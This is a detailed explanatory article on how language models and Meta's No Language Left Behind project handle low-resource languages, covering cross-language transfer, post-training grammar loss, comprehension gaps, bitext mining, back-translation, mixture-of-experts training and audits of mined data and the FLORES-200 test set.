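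Training on related languages tends to produce similar gradients. Swedish and Danish share many words, such as *hus* ("house"), and therefore many tokens, and they put words in a similar order. What the model learns about the words that follow *hus* in Swedish is likely to be useful in Danish. Some transfer also occurs between languages with little in common. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) cites work by Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) showing that LLMs use shared representations of grammatical concepts across very different languages.

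Sharing tokens across languages can also cause trouble. The string *gift* means a present in English, poison in German, and either poison or "married" in Swedish. The model has to infer the language from the surrounding words. A large model trained on plenty of text in all three languages can manage this easily, but a small model has less capacity to keep such patterns apart.

When the gradients of different languages conflict, the mix of training text affects which language is learned less well. A batch of text from several languages moves the weights by −η Σ q(b)g_b, where η is the learning rate, q(b) is language b's share of the batch, and g_b is its gradient. TildeOpen's training data has about 100 times as much English as Icelandic, even after repetition, so English usually has far more influence on the update. Raising Icelandic's share increases its influence but reduces that of other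 languages.

Overlap may also help at the vocabulary level. Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, found that the token premiums of Guarani and Quechua were about 24% lower with the tokeniser of Tucano, a Brazilian model built for Portuguese, than with the best of six widely used tokenisers. Câmara suggests that spelling conventions shared with Portuguese explain part of this. Another part may arise because Tucano's tokeniser needs more tokens for English than for Portuguese, and a high English count lowers every premium. The comparison uses only one text, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and Câmara founded a company that develops language models.

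Outside researchers cannot easily measure transfer or interference in a commercial model, because a clean test would need a second model trained without the language in question. They can, however, compare a model before and after post-training if both versions are published, as they are for many open models.

### What post-training does to grammar

Developers do most post-training in a few large languages. Chen and Jumelet tested whether this harms a model's grammar in the others, using MultiBLiMP, a set of 121,305 sentence pairs in 101 languages. The two sentences in each pair differ in one inflection, as in "The points system acts as a guide" and "The points system act as a guide". A model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

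The study tested models from six families in four ways. The sentences appeared alone in the first test, after a line in English naming the language in the second, and after a similar line in the language itself in the third. In the fourth, the model was asked which sentence was correct. The table gives average accuracy for the largest model in each family when the sentences stood alone, with languages grouped by the amount of text they have in Common Crawl.

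| Tokens in Common Crawl | Languages | Before post-training | After | Loss in points | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 billion | 7 | 97.9% | 94.5% | 3.3 | 7% |
| 1 to 100 billion | 38 | 93.9% | 89.9% | 3.9 | 9% |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | 83.2% | 79.0% | 4.2 | 13% |
| Up to 10 million | 36 | 65.3% | 62.5% | 2.8 | 18% |

Chen and Jumelet conclude that low-resource languages pay the highest price. That depends on how one counts. In plain percentage points, the languages with the least text lost the least, because the models knew so little of their grammar to begin with. These languages lose most only as a share of the accuracy above guessing, which is

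(accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − 50%)

The last column shows the result of applying this formula to the group averages. The group with the least text also includes Gothic and Hittite, which nobody has spoken for centuries, so its average is weak evidence about any living community.

Single sentence pairs provide better evidence. Post-training mostly damaged judgments in which the model had low confidence, and these are more common in small languages. But when Chen and Jumelet compared pairs on which models had been equally confident, the odds of losing a correct judgment were still 2.3 to 4.3 times higher in the lowest group than in the highest, in all six families. Judgments in small languages therefore do seem more fragile, though the effect on these languages' average scores is modest.

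It is less clear how much of this loss a user would notice. Chen and Jumelet scored the original models on plain text and the post-trained ones on sentences in their usual chat format, so the format may account for part of the drop. When they asked the models directly which sentence was correct, average accuracy barely changed, from 70.1% to 69.6%. That test is also limited, because some models did little better than guessing even before post-training.

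The damage also varied greatly between model families. By the share-of-accuracy measure, Gemma 4 lost 31% and TinyAya, a small multilingual model from Cohere, lost 1.4%. Developers can apparently avoid most of the loss, but they have not published enough about their methods to show how. Users can add an introductory line in the language being tested, which recovered some accuracy and helped most in low-resource languages. These results cover only agreement between subjects and verbs or participles, a small part of grammar.

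### How much comprehension models lose

Grammar tests do not show whether a model can use what it reads. The most controlled measurement of this is an experiment by da Silva and Eicher that changed only the language of a passage. They took 150 articles from the Jehovah's Witnesses' online library, which has human translations in many languages missing from other test sets. They used 18 languages: English as the reference, Portuguese as a well-resourced comparison, and 16 others ranging from Icelandic to Fon, which is spoken in Benin. Each model received the whole article and answered questions about it in English.

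The main score measured how many words an answer shared with a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.456 when the passage was in English and 0.078 less in the 16 other languages, which is the 17% drop mentioned earlier. Because the score measures word overlap, this does not mean that the models got 17% more questions wrong.

All five models had a performance gap across languages, from 0.062 for GPT-5.6 Terra to 0.101 for Claude Sonnet 5, which also had the highest score in English. The most common fault was an incomplete answer. Claims that the passage did not support were the second most common, but considerably less frequent.

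Most of the loss was not specific to low-resource languages. Scores fell by 0.061 with Portuguese passages and by an average of 0.016 more with passages in the 16 other languages. That extra drop was about a fifth of the average total for those languages. Compared with Portuguese, the drop was 0.043 to 0.059 larger for Quechua, Aymara and Fon, and 0.016 smaller for Swahili.

The scoring may partly explain why models had so much trouble with Portuguese. The reference answers were in English, as were the articles that most of the questions came from. A model reading the English article can repeat its exact wording, but a model reading the Portuguese version has to translate and may use a correct synonym that earns no credit. If so, the 0.061 overstates the difficulty of Portuguese, and comparing smaller languages with Portuguese rather than English gives a better idea of what their speakers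 lose.

A small side test supports the idea that the worst cases are real failures of reading. Da Silva and Eicher gave four of the models 36 questions without any passage, and the average score was 0.285. Adding the passage in English raised the score by 0.147, in Portuguese by 0.087, and in Fon by only 0.006. The languages also ranked in a similar order when three of the models answered questions on FLORES-200 passages, which are unrelated to religion.

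Human raters gave weaker support for the gap. They compared pairs of English answers to the same question, one based on a passage in a higher-resource language and the other on a passage in a lower-resource language. In 138 clear choices, they preferred the higher-resource answer 61.6% of the time. They hardly agreed with each other when rating single answers. Their agreement on how adequate an answer was reached 0.07, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The human judgments therefore give some support for the direction of the gap, but the estimate of its size depends on the automatic score.

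Da Silva and Eicher also looked for causes. Languages in lower Joshi classes tended to lose more (the correlation of −0.594 reported earlier), while writing in a non-Latin script made no measurable difference. Languages with higher token premiums also seemed to lose more, but the correlation of 0.455 was inconclusive and fell to 0.100 after allowing for resource class. With only 16 languages, a real effect could easily go undetected. The premiums also came from GPT-4's old tokeniser, although none of the five models was GPT-4. The result is still compatible with the training experiments above, in which tokenisers had a modest effect on quality. Lack of text looks like the larger problem, and languages with little text also tend to have high premiums.

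Every answer was in English, so the design didn't measure how well the models write in Fon or Quechua. They generally read small languages better than they write them, so someone who needs the reply in their own language could see a larger drop in performance.

### Answering in Kazakh and Mongolian

*Left Behind* (Beibitkhan, 2026) had eight models write answers to 50 questions in English, Kazakh and Mongolian, using the language of the question. The questions covered facts, reasoning, technical subjects, and Kazakh and Mongolian culture. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used an answer sheet to grade the replies for accuracy, fluency and completeness. Scores are percentages of the maximum.

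| Models | English | Kazakh | Mongolian |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 90.7 | 76.9 | 74.0 |
| Five trained mainly on English (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick) | 92.2 | 88.2 | 87.3 |
| Qwen3, DeepSeek V3.2 | 91.2 | 79.2 | 75.3 |
| Aya Expanse | 82.3 | 15.7 | 4.7 |

Beibitkhan's main result is an average loss of 13.8 points in Kazakh and 16.7 in Mongolian. About half of that comes from Aya Expanse, also from Cohere, which often replied in Kyrgyz to questions in Kazakh and produced garbled Mongolian. Without it, the average losses are about 6 points in Kazakh and 8 in Mongolian. For the five models in the second row, they are 4 and 5.

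Aya's use of Kyrgyz shows that similarity between languages can also cause errors. Kazakh and Kyrgyz are closely related, so training on one should help a model understand the other. But the model also has to keep them apart when it writes, and if it was trained on little text in either, it may write in the wrong one. A test with English-only replies, such as da Silva and Eicher's, would not have exposed this failure.

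The other seven models wrote Mongolian that the grader considered almost flawless, but the content was worse than in English. Fluency in Mongolian averaged 87.5% across all eight models. Aya's total score was so low that its fluency was at most about 14%, so the others must have averaged at least 98%. Nearly all of their 8-point loss must therefore have been in accuracy and completeness. Users have little reason to distrust such fluent replies. A person fluent in Mongolian might have marked the language more strictly than Claude did, and with only 50 questions the exact figures are uncertain.

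Replies also took longer in Kazakh and Mongolian, averaging 14.6 and 25 seconds respectively, compared with 7.3 in English, even though the English replies contained the most words. Token premiums would produce this pattern, but so could differences in server load or in the amount of hidden reasoning.

Beibitkhan then had the models translate each question into English, answer it in English and translate the answer back. This raised the scores of Qwen3 and DeepSeek by 2.2 points in Kazakh and 4.3 in Mongolian, and lowered those of the five stronger models by about 1 point. Beibitkhan suggests that the stronger models already rely on English internally. If so, translating the question first will not eliminate these models' remaining losses in Kazakh and Mongolian.

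## How No Language Left Behind makes training text

Most of NLLB's languages had so little parallel text that Meta's researchers had to produce most of it themselves. They paid translators for a few thousand sentences in the languages with the least material. They then collected ordinary web text, searched it for sentence pairs with the same meaning in two languages, and used early translation models to make more pairs.

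### Seed sentences

The hand-translated set, NLLB-Seed, starts from 6,193 sentences in English Wikipedia. According to *No Language Left Behind*, the researchers chose articles using a list of topics that every Wikipedia should cover, and took three consecutive sentences from each to give translators some context. The translations gave the language classifier examples that were certainly in the right language, and later helped train the sentence encoders and the translation model.

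The paper gives the size of the set as 39 languages in one place and 43 language pairs in another. The full set of 43 includes 39 languages that translators worked into directly from English. It also includes Ligurian, spoken around Genoa, for which they translated half of the sentences by way of Italian. The other three are second-script versions of Acehnese, Banjar and Tamasheq, which translators converted from the Latin-script versions.

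A few thousand good sentences trained better translation models than a larger amount of poor text. The researchers trained small models to translate between English and four languages: Balinese, Dinka, Nigerian Fulfulde and Maori. Models trained only on the seed sentences averaged 17.4 on chrF++, a translation quality score from 0 to 100. Models trained on public parallel text averaged 14.5, although there was 1.6 to 5 times as much of it. Models trained on both averaged 20.5.

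The extra quantity of text does not explain that last gain. In another test, the researchers replaced about 6,200 of the public sentences with the seed sentences, keeping the total the same, and the average score rose from 14.4 to 20.0. (These averages are calculated from the eight scores in the paper and do not match its printed averages of 17.8 and 26.6.) Translations that score 20 are still very poor, so the seed set could only be a starting point.

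It also contains little local knowledge, since the sentences reflect what editors of the English Wikipedia find relevant, as the paper acknowledges.

### Finding text in the right language

To collect web text, the researchers needed a classifier that could identify all their languages and was fast enough to process billions of sentences. They used fastText, a simple and widely used method. It breaks a text into overlapping runs of two to five characters and looks up a learned vector for each run. It then uses these vectors to compute a probability for each language.

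Because the calculation is simple, people can see how much each run of characters contributed to a decision. The team built a viewing tool for linguists, who traced many errors to mislabelled training text. For example, Indonesian websites had collections of Javanese poems, and some sentences labelled Turkish or Dutch were in English. The linguists helped write rules to remove such examples. One rule discards a sentence if fewer than 80% of its characters belong to the language's usual set. For scripts with thousands of characters, such as Chinese, at least half must come from the expected script. A separate classifier removes stray English.

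Costa-jussà and colleagues compared the result with public classifiers, including Google's CLD3 and LangId, on FLORES-200. The table covers the 78 languages that all three support.

| Classifier | Languages or labels in total | F1 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangId | 97 | 92.0 | 0.0874% |
| CLD3 | 107 | 97.7 | 0.0238% |
| NLLB | 218 | 98.8 | 0.0133% |

NLLB's classifier had a small advantage here because the team had tuned it on another part of FLORES-200. On web text, it scored much lower but was further ahead of CLD3. For that test, the researchers had people check several thousand web sentences in languages that an earlier version had handled poorly. On the languages that both classifiers cover, NLLB's scored 79.1 and CLD3 scored 64.4.

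As with GlotLID, even this false-positive rate would leave a rare language's corpus mostly in other languages. The pipeline therefore classifies the language of each paragraph, splits the paragraph into sentences, classifies each sentence, and discards any sentence whose label differs from the paragraph's.

It also discards labels with low confidence. The threshold is 0.9 for high-resource languages and usually 0.5 for the rest. The researchers lowered it to between 0.2 and 0.4 for languages where the classifier is rarely confident, because otherwise they would have had almost no text in those languages. The lower threshold presumably lets in more errors.

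After further cleaning and deduplication, 107.9 billion web paragraphs yielded 43.7 billion sentences. English accounted for 21.5 billion of them, even though the team had kept only the best 30% or so of its English text. All the low-resource languages together had 3.6 billion.

### Teaching an encoder a new language

The next step is to find which of these sentences are translations of each other. An encoder turns each sentence into a sentence embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that is like a position in space. The encoder is trained to place sentences with the same meaning close together, whatever their language. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated.

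Meta already had such an encoder, LASER, for 93 languages. Retraining it for every new group of languages would have been expensive. Each retrained version would also have placed sentences differently, so the team would have had to encode all 21.5 billion English sentences again.

Heffernan, Çelebi and Schwenk (2022), in *Bitext Mining Using Distilled Sentence Representations for Low-Resource Languages*, solved this by training a separate "student" encoder for each new language or small group of related ones. An improved LASER acts as the "teacher". To learn Wolof, which is spoken in Senegal, the student receives a Wolof sentence and the teacher receives its English translation. Training changes only the student, to reduce

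loss = 1 − cos(student(Wolof sentence), teacher(English translation))

The student learns to place a Wolof sentence where the teacher places its translation. Wolof has little parallel text, so the student also trains on two million English sentences and two million English–Spanish pairs, which keep its embeddings in the teacher's space. Researchers can then compare the trained student's embeddings directly with the stored English ones or with those of any other student. The team trained students for 148 languages and named the collection LASER3.

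Heffernan and colleagues tested the encoders on FLORES-200 by measuring how often the best English match for a sentence was wrong. For Tigrinya, spoken in Eritrea and Ethiopia, the error rate fell from 92.9% with the teacher to 0.9% with a student trained on Amharic as well as Tigrinya. For Wolof, the error rate was 71% with the original LASER and 21% with a basic student. Also training the student to guess hidden words, which requires only Wolof text, lowered the rate to 13%. Starting the training with short fragments of each sentence and gradually lengthening them lowered it to 6%.

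These figures make the task look easier than it is. The test has about a thousand English candidates, while the real search has 21.5 billion, including far more wrong sentences that closely resemble the right one. *xSIM++* (2023) also warns that this error rate is a limited guide to how well an encoder will find translations.

### The margin score

The search compares every sentence in one language with every sentence in the other, a method that *CCMatrix* (2019) had already used to collect billions of pairs. The two sentences do not have to come from related pages, which especially helps small languages because few websites publish the same article in Wolof and English.

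The pipeline could simply accept every pair whose cosine exceeds some threshold, but cosines are not on the same scale for all sentences. NLLB instead divides the cosine by the typical cosine in the neighbourhood:

score(x, y) = cos(x, y) / {[A(x) + A(y)] / 2}

Here x and y are the two sentences. A(x) is the average cosine between x and its four nearest neighbours in the other language, and A(y) is the same for y. The pipeline keeps pairs that score at least 1.06. Two invented pairs show the effect:

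| | cos(x, y) | A(x) | A(y) | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.80 / 0.72 = 1.11 | Keep |
| Pair 2 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 / 0.83 = 1.02 | Reject |

A fixed cosine threshold of 0.82 would have kept pair 2 and rejected pair 1. Pair 2 has the higher cosine, but its sentences are almost as close to several others as they are to each other, so the high cosine is weak evidence that they are translations. Generic sentences such as "Thank you for your message" often have this problem because they resemble thousands of others online. In pair 1, each sentence is clearly closer to its partner than to its other neighbours, as one would expect of a real translation.

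The formula also shows why the team removed duplicates first. Suppose the web contained four copies of the correct translation in pair 1. All four would be nearest neighbours of x, so A(x) would rise to 0.80. The score would then fall to 0.80 / 0.77 = 1.04, and the pipeline would reject a correct pair.

Even after deduplication, the score can match sentences that are not translations of each other. A sentence with no translation anywhere on the web still has a nearest neighbour, and the pair passes if that neighbour is much closer than the rest.

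### Back-translation

Mining finds matching translations for only some of the sentences in a language, and back-translation makes use of the rest. To improve translation from English into Yorùbá, for example, researchers take a real Yorùbá sentence and have an existing model translate it into English. They then train the new model to translate the machine's English back into the original Yorùbá. The machine's errors are therefore mostly in the input, and the new model still learns to write Yorùbá from sentences that people wrote. Unlike the seed sentences, these sentences can be about anything Yorùbá speakers write about online.

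NLLB used two kinds of model to make back-translations. A large neural model produced them for 261 directions (a direction is one language into another). For 76 directions where an early model did badly, the team added an older statistical method that translates phrase by phrase. Its translations were much worse on average, but adding them still improved the final result slightly. *No Language Left Behind* suggests that the two methods make different, complementary errors. The team also tagged each training example to show whether it was mined or came from one of the two back-translation systems, and this helped too.

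Poor models produce poor back-translations, so languages with the least data benefit least from the method. In the small experiment with four languages, back-translation raised the scores of models trained on public text alone by 1.9 points, and by 2.7 points when seed sentences had replaced some of that text.

### How much the new text helped

Mining produced 761 million sentence pairs between English and 148 other languages, and 302 million across 1,465 language pairings that don't include English. These add up to 1,063 million, although both of the project's papers give the total as more than 1,100 million.

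The researchers trained the same model with and without the new material to measure its benefit. The table shows the gains in chrF++ for the 84 languages with fewer than 100,000 public sentence pairs. In the team's tests with human raters, differences as small as 0.5 chrF++ were often noticeable.

| Direction | From mining | From adding back-translation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into English | +12.5 | +6.1 | +18.6 |
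| Out of English | +4.7 | +1.9 | +6.6 |
| Between other languages | +7.5 | +1.4 | +8.9 |

Costa-jussà and colleagues credit the 12.5-point gain to mining and back-translation together, but the fuller account in *No Language Left Behind* attributes it to mining alone. Translation out of English, which speakers of these languages need in order to read English material, improved about a third as much as translation into English. One likely reason is that the model learns to write English from every pair into English, but learns to write each small language only from that language's own pairs.

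### Languages with almost no web text

Mining works only if there is text to mine, as these results for translation into English show:

| Language | Sentences collected | Pairs mined | BLEU with mined pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papiamento (Caribbean) | 28 million | 7.3 million | 40.9 |
| Sundanese (Indonesia) | 8.2 million | 6.1 million | 28.5 |
| Kabuverdianu (Cape Verde) | 227,000 | 656,000 | 4.9 |
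| Tamasheq (Sahara and Sahel) | 23,000 | 240,000 | 1.2 |

Papiamento and Kabuverdianu are both creoles related to Portuguese, and each started with only 5,000 or 6,000 sentences of parallel text. They differed mainly in how much ordinary text the team could find.

The two smallest languages also have more pairs than sentences. Tamasheq has over ten pairs for every sentence, but each sentence is unlikely to have ten English translations on the web. Many English sentences with no Tamasheq translation were probably matched with the closest Tamasheq sentence. The encoder was also weak, with an error rate of 24% on the FLORES-200 test.

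Printed material could supply more text, but *Mobilizing the Archive* (2026) found that established embedding-based methods like these performed poorly on scanned documents in extremely low-resource languages. Researchers cannot easily find more parallel text unless they already have enough to train a good encoder.

### What auditors found in the mined pairs

Since 2022, several teams have read samples of the mined text. In *Quality Does Matter* (2024), Ranathunga, de Silva and colleagues had 15 translators rate NLLB's pairs in English, Sinhala and Tamil. The researchers compared random samples with samples from the 25,000 pairs that LASER3 scored highest.

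| Language pair | Wrong in the random sample | Wrong in the top 25,000 |
|---|---|---|
| English–Sinhala | 56% | 20% |
| English–Tamil | 44% | 12% |
| Sinhala–Tamil | 20% | 2% |

Nearly all the errors were misaligned pairs, in which both sentences are in the right language but mean different things. For example, the pipeline matched "God is All-knowing All-aware" with a Sinhala sentence meaning "Our teacher the Lord Buddha is all-knowing". The two sentences have a similar structure and topic, so their embeddings are close. A model trained on many such pairs could learn to replace one religion with another.

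For English–Sinhala and English–Tamil, models trained on the top 25,000 pairs did better than models trained on a human-curated corpus. But 25,000 is only about 0.1% of the 24 million English–Sinhala pairs. When Ranathunga and colleagues paid translators to correct the top pairs, the work took almost as long as translating from scratch and brought little further improvement.

The data for large languages is noisy too. NLLB took its English pairs for languages such as German and Chinese from CCMatrix. *Quality Beyond A Glance* (van Noord, Esplà-Gomis and colleagues, 2025) checked CCMatrix in a study of 11 language pairs and found that well under half of its sentence pairs were reasonably clean. *Quality at a Glance* (2021) had already found that, on average, two thirds of the samples from WikiMatrix, an earlier collection mined with LASER, were misaligned, so Meta's researchers knew when they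 built NLLB that mining was error-prone.

The No Language Left Behind team filtered the pairs again before training the final model, so the final training data was probably cleaner than the audited files. They removed pairs with very different lengths, the wrong language label, duplicated text or offensive words on one side only. But none of these filters compares meanings, so the pair about God and the Buddha could have passed them all.

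### Close relatives and dialects

The worst results come from languages with close relatives and no single standard spelling. Signoroni and Rychlý (2026), in *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, audited text in Lombard, which about 3.5 million people speak in northern Italy and southern Switzerland. They sampled 100 of NLLB's 8.7 million mined Lombard–English pairs and found 99 unusable. In samples from the current version of the seed data, at least 99% were usable.

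This is hard to reconcile with NLLB's own test, in which mined pairs gave Lombard a BLEU score above 20. One possible explanation is the size of the collection. If 1% of the pairs are good, there are about 87,000 good pairs, 14 times the number in the seed set. The true share could also be several times higher than 1%, because the sample was only 100.

Signoroni and Rychlý sorted the usable Lombard sentences in the seed data by spelling system and found none in the systems of Eastern Lombard, the variety spoken around Brescia and Bergamo. A classifier or encoder that learns Lombard from these sentences may fail to recognise Eastern text, which would leave the same gap in the mined data.

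In *Climbing the Ladder*, Meoli and Wdowiak (2026) suspect that something similar happened with Sicilian. About a third of NLLB's mined Sicilian sentences are in local dialect, some are actually Corsican, and very few are paired with a valid translation. Sicilian has had a fairly consistent literary standard for centuries, but some of the seed sentences follow local pronunciation instead. Meoli and Wdowiak think these spellings resemble Corsican closely enough to have misled the encoder, but they have not tested this by training an encoder on different seed sentences.

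Most of the mined Sicilian sentences are in the literary standard, but the English sentences paired with them are wrong. Meoli and Wdowiak therefore discarded the English and had a model translate the Sicilian into English and Italian. They scored the new pairs to pick out standard Sicilian, which left 549,486 pairs with English and 689,840 with Italian. They trained NLLB's model further on these pairs, then on text from a bilingual Sicilian literary journal and other curated sources. This improved translation into Sicilian more than translation from it.

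## How the No Language Left Behind model was trained and tested

Meta's researchers combined the seed, mined and back-translated text into more than 18 billion sentence pairs in 1,220 language pairings. They trained their model, NLLB-200, on both directions of each pairing, or 2,440 directions in total. The model covers 202 languages and can translate in 40,602 directions, so it had no direct examples for 94% of them. If the training text has no Wolof–Icelandic sentences, for example, the model has to rely on what it learned from translating each language to and from others.

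The encoder receives a label for the source language but not for the target language, which helps the model translate these unseen pairings. *No Language Left Behind* reports that translation of these pairings got worse when the encoder also received a target label. Without that label, the encoder probably has to represent the meaning in a form that suits any language.

### A network with 128 experts

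A model for 202 languages needs a lot of capacity, because otherwise the languages interfere with each other. But enlarging an ordinary network increases the computation needed for every token. NLLB-200 avoids much of this increase with a design called a mixture of experts, in which some layers contain many sub-networks (the experts) and each token passes through only a few of them.

NLLB-200 has 54.5 billion parameters. Every fourth layer of its encoder and decoder contains 128 experts. A small gating network scores the experts for each token, picks the top two and combines their outputs:

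output(x) = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x)

Here x is the token's vector, E₁ and E₂ are the chosen experts, and g₁ and g₂ are the weights the gating network gives them. If the layers are the same size as those in the team's ordinary 3.3-billion-parameter model, the experts hold about 51 billion parameters, but each token uses fewer than 1 billion of them.

The gating network could end up sending most tokens to a few favourite experts, so training adds a penalty for uneven use:

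penalty = N × Σ fₑpₑ

N is the number of experts, fₑ is the share of tokens for which the gating network ranks expert e first, and pₑ is the average probability it assigns to that expert. With 128 experts, the penalty is 1 if they all get equal use and 128 if one expert gets every token with probability 1.

The model learns which experts to use during training, without anyone assigning languages to them. Costa-jussà and colleagues compared the experts used for each language at different depths of the network. In the last encoder layers, the choice of experts hardly depended on the language. In the last decoder layers, where the model chooses the output words, it used different experts for different languages and similar ones for related languages. The Arabic dialects clustered together, as did the Benue–Congo languages of Africa and the languages written in Devanagari, the script of Hindi.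 This pattern is consistent with the experts sharing learned information between related languages and keeping unrelated ones apart, but it does not prove that the experts improve translation.

The measured benefit was small at first. In a trial with 53 languages, the researchers compared a mixture of 64 experts with an ordinary network that needed about the same computation. For languages with very little parallel text, the mixture scored 2.0 points lower on chrF++ when translating out of English and 2.8 points lower into English, because it had enough capacity to memorise their small datasets. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, removed most of this deficit. Even then, the mixture scored on average only 0.6 points higher than the ordinary network out of English, and no higher in other directions.

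### Reducing overfitting in small languages

The team developed a stronger remedy called expert output masking. For a random share of tokens during training, the model discards the output of one or both chosen experts, so it cannot rely on one expert having memorised a particular sentence. In the 53-language trial, masking raised scores for very low-resource languages by another 0.9 points out of English and 0.6 into English. Another method, in which the network learned which tokens needed experts, did slightly better but took 18% to 25% more computation to train.

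The second remedy was a curriculum, a schedule that adds some translation directions late in training. The researchers first trained a model on all directions at once and noted when it began to overfit in each. They then restarted training and waited until near the end to add the directions that had overfit quickly, so that the model would train on their few sentences fewer times. Training lasted 300,000 updates.

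| Added at update | Directions | Of which low-resource |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 822 | 673 |
| 170,000 | 506 | 449 |
| 230,000 | 455 | 444 |
| 270,000 | 657 | 612 |

Most of the translation directions in the first group are also low-resource, so having little human-translated text did not by itself mean a direction was added late in training. A simpler schedule based only on the number of sentence pairs worked less well for translating very low-resource languages into English.

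Costa-jussà and colleagues report how the two remedies changed chrF++ scores on FLORES-200:

| Training | Very low-resource into English | High-resource into English | Very low-resource out of English | High-resource out of English | Between other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic mixture of experts | 52.5 | 64.0 | 39.0 | 54.3 | 41.9 |
| With curriculum | 55.4 | 64.5 | 39.5 | 54.7 | 42.7 |
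| With curriculum and masking | 56.4 | 61.4 | 41.2 | 52.9 | 44.9 |

Together, the remedies raised scores for translation into English by 3.9 points for very low-resource languages and lowered them by 2.6 points for high-resource languages. The curriculum produced most of the gain and none of the loss. Masking raised scores by 1 point for the smallest languages and lowered them by 3.1 points for the largest. This is a reasonable trade for a project that aims to help small languages, since large ones already had good translation software.

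The last row is less certain than the other two. The paper gives its overall average as 51.0, but the averages for the three types of direction give 49.2. *No Language Left Behind* also has a row identical to the first one, but there it appears to describe a model that already used masking. In that version, adding the curriculum left high-resource translation into English at 64.2. Both papers report the gain for small languages, but only the later one reports the loss for large ones.

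The researchers also tried removing random stretches of words from sentences and training the model to restore them. This method needs text in only one language, and in the 53-language trial it raised scores for translation from very low-resource languages into English by 1.9 points. The benefit disappeared once the training data included mined and back-translated text, which already drew on the same web sentences, so they left the method out.

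Few people can run a model with 54.5 billion parameters, so the team also released ordinary networks with 3.3 billion, 1.3 billion and 600 million parameters. Most of the outside tests described below used these smaller versions.

### How the FLORES-200 test set was made

FLORES-200 consists of 3,001 English sentences from 842 web articles, with human translations into all the other languages. The English sentences average 21 words and come in about equal parts from Wikinews, Wikivoyage (a travel guide) and Wikijunior (books for children). The researchers published about two thirds of the translations and kept the rest hidden on an evaluation server, so that developers could not train on them.

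Translators had to be native speakers with at least two years' experience, and a separate group of native speakers reviewed their work. The two groups first agreed on matters such as spelling and borrowed words. The translators then completed 200 sentences for review before translating the rest. At the end, reviewers scored a 20% sample, and a language entered the set only if it scored at least 90%. A language took 119 days on average, and the slowest took 287. Sicilian and Buginese (an Indonesian language) were among the hardest.

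Translators usually worked from English, but for some Arabic dialects they adapted the text from Modern Standard Arabic. Qualified people were scarce. When the team could not find reviewers who met the original requirements for a small language, it accepted people with more general language degrees, or with long commercial experience and no degree. The most common errors in the finished translations were mistranslations and unnatural phrasing.

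### What the 44% improvement means

The claim that NLLB-200 was 44% better than earlier systems comes from a comparison on FLORES-101, the 101-language predecessor of FLORES-200. The best earlier system, DeltaLM, averaged 16.7 spBLEU across about 10,000 translation directions, and NLLB-200 averaged 24.0, an increase of 7.3 points, or 44%. The comparison does not measure translation quality for the languages that NLLB added, because earlier systems did not cover them.

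The average also hides a large difference between directions:

| Direction | DeltaLM | NLLB-200 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into English | 33.2 | 41.2 | 24% |
| Out of English | 26.6 | 34.0 | 28% |
| Between other languages | 16.4 | 23.7 | 45% |

The 101 languages form 10,100 translation directions, and only 200 of them involve English, so the overall figure almost entirely reflects translation between other languages, such as Swahili into Korean. For translation between a small language and English, which is probably a more common need, the score improved by about a quarter. These percentages are changes in spBLEU score, and a translation that scores 44% higher is not necessarily 44% more useful.

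### Human ratings and use on Wikipedia

The researchers also had people rate NLLB's output. Their scale, XSTS, runs from 1 to 5 and puts meaning ahead of fluency. A 1 means the translation shares very little with the source, and a 2 means important information differs or is missing. At 3, the lowest acceptable score, only unimportant details differ. A 4 is a close paraphrase, and a 5 means the two sentences are fully equivalent, including in tone and formality.

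Some raters are stricter than others, which would make scores for different languages hard to compare. All the raters in a study therefore also scored a common set of machine translations into English. In its simplest form, the correction is

adjusted score = raw score − (raters' average on the common set − 3)

If the raters for one direction average 3.4 on the common set, where 3 is typical, they are generous by 0.4, so a raw score of 4.2 is corrected to 3.8. The team used a slightly more complicated version of this correction that keeps scores between 1 and 5. It raised the rank correlation between human ratings and spBLEU from 0.63 to 0.71.

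NLLB-200 averaged 4.26 on XSTS across 55 translation directions. It scored above 4 in 38 of them and above 3 in all but three or four. These scores are strong evidence that its translations are usable in those directions, but the 55 are a tiny sample of the 40,602. The test sentences came from FLORES-200, so the ratings do not show how well the model translates conversation or stories. XSTS also gives little weight to fluency, so a translation could score well and still sound odd to a native speaker.

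Among the translation services used on Wikipedia, NLLB had the lowest deletion rate and the highest share of translations in which editors changed less than 10% of the text. This suggests that editors found its output good enough to publish, although they may have edited lightly because they were in a hurry. The figures cover only the first few months after release.

### Errors in the test set

Most of these results depend on the quality of the human translations in FLORES-200. If a reference translation is wrong, a correct machine translation can score lower for differing from it. Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Languages Still Left Behind*, checked the current version, FLORES+, in four languages. For each language, one native speaker fluent in English examined the first 50 sentences.

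| Language | Sentences with no errors | Sentences with critical errors | Quality score | Score weighted by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 34 | 4 | 76% | 83% |
| Asante Twi (Ghana) | 27 | 0 | 70% | 94% |
| South Azerbaijani | 12 | 1 | 64% | 86% |
| Jinghpaw (Myanmar) | 1 | 13 | 40% | 71% |

A critical error makes a translation unfit for use. For example, in one English sentence, police ask protesters to move back onto the pavement because officers have to balance the right to protest against the growing traffic, but in the Jinghpaw translation, they tell people to move aside and organise the houses that were blocking the way.

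Taguchi and colleagues conclude that the translations fall short of the 90% standard, but their scores are not directly comparable with it because the creators of FLORES never published the exact formula behind the 90%. The researchers devised their own formulas instead. Their main score gives full marks for a correct sentence, two thirds for a minor error, one third for a major error and nothing for a critical one. Their alternative score subtracts points for errors in proportion to the number of words, and Asante Twi passes on that measure.

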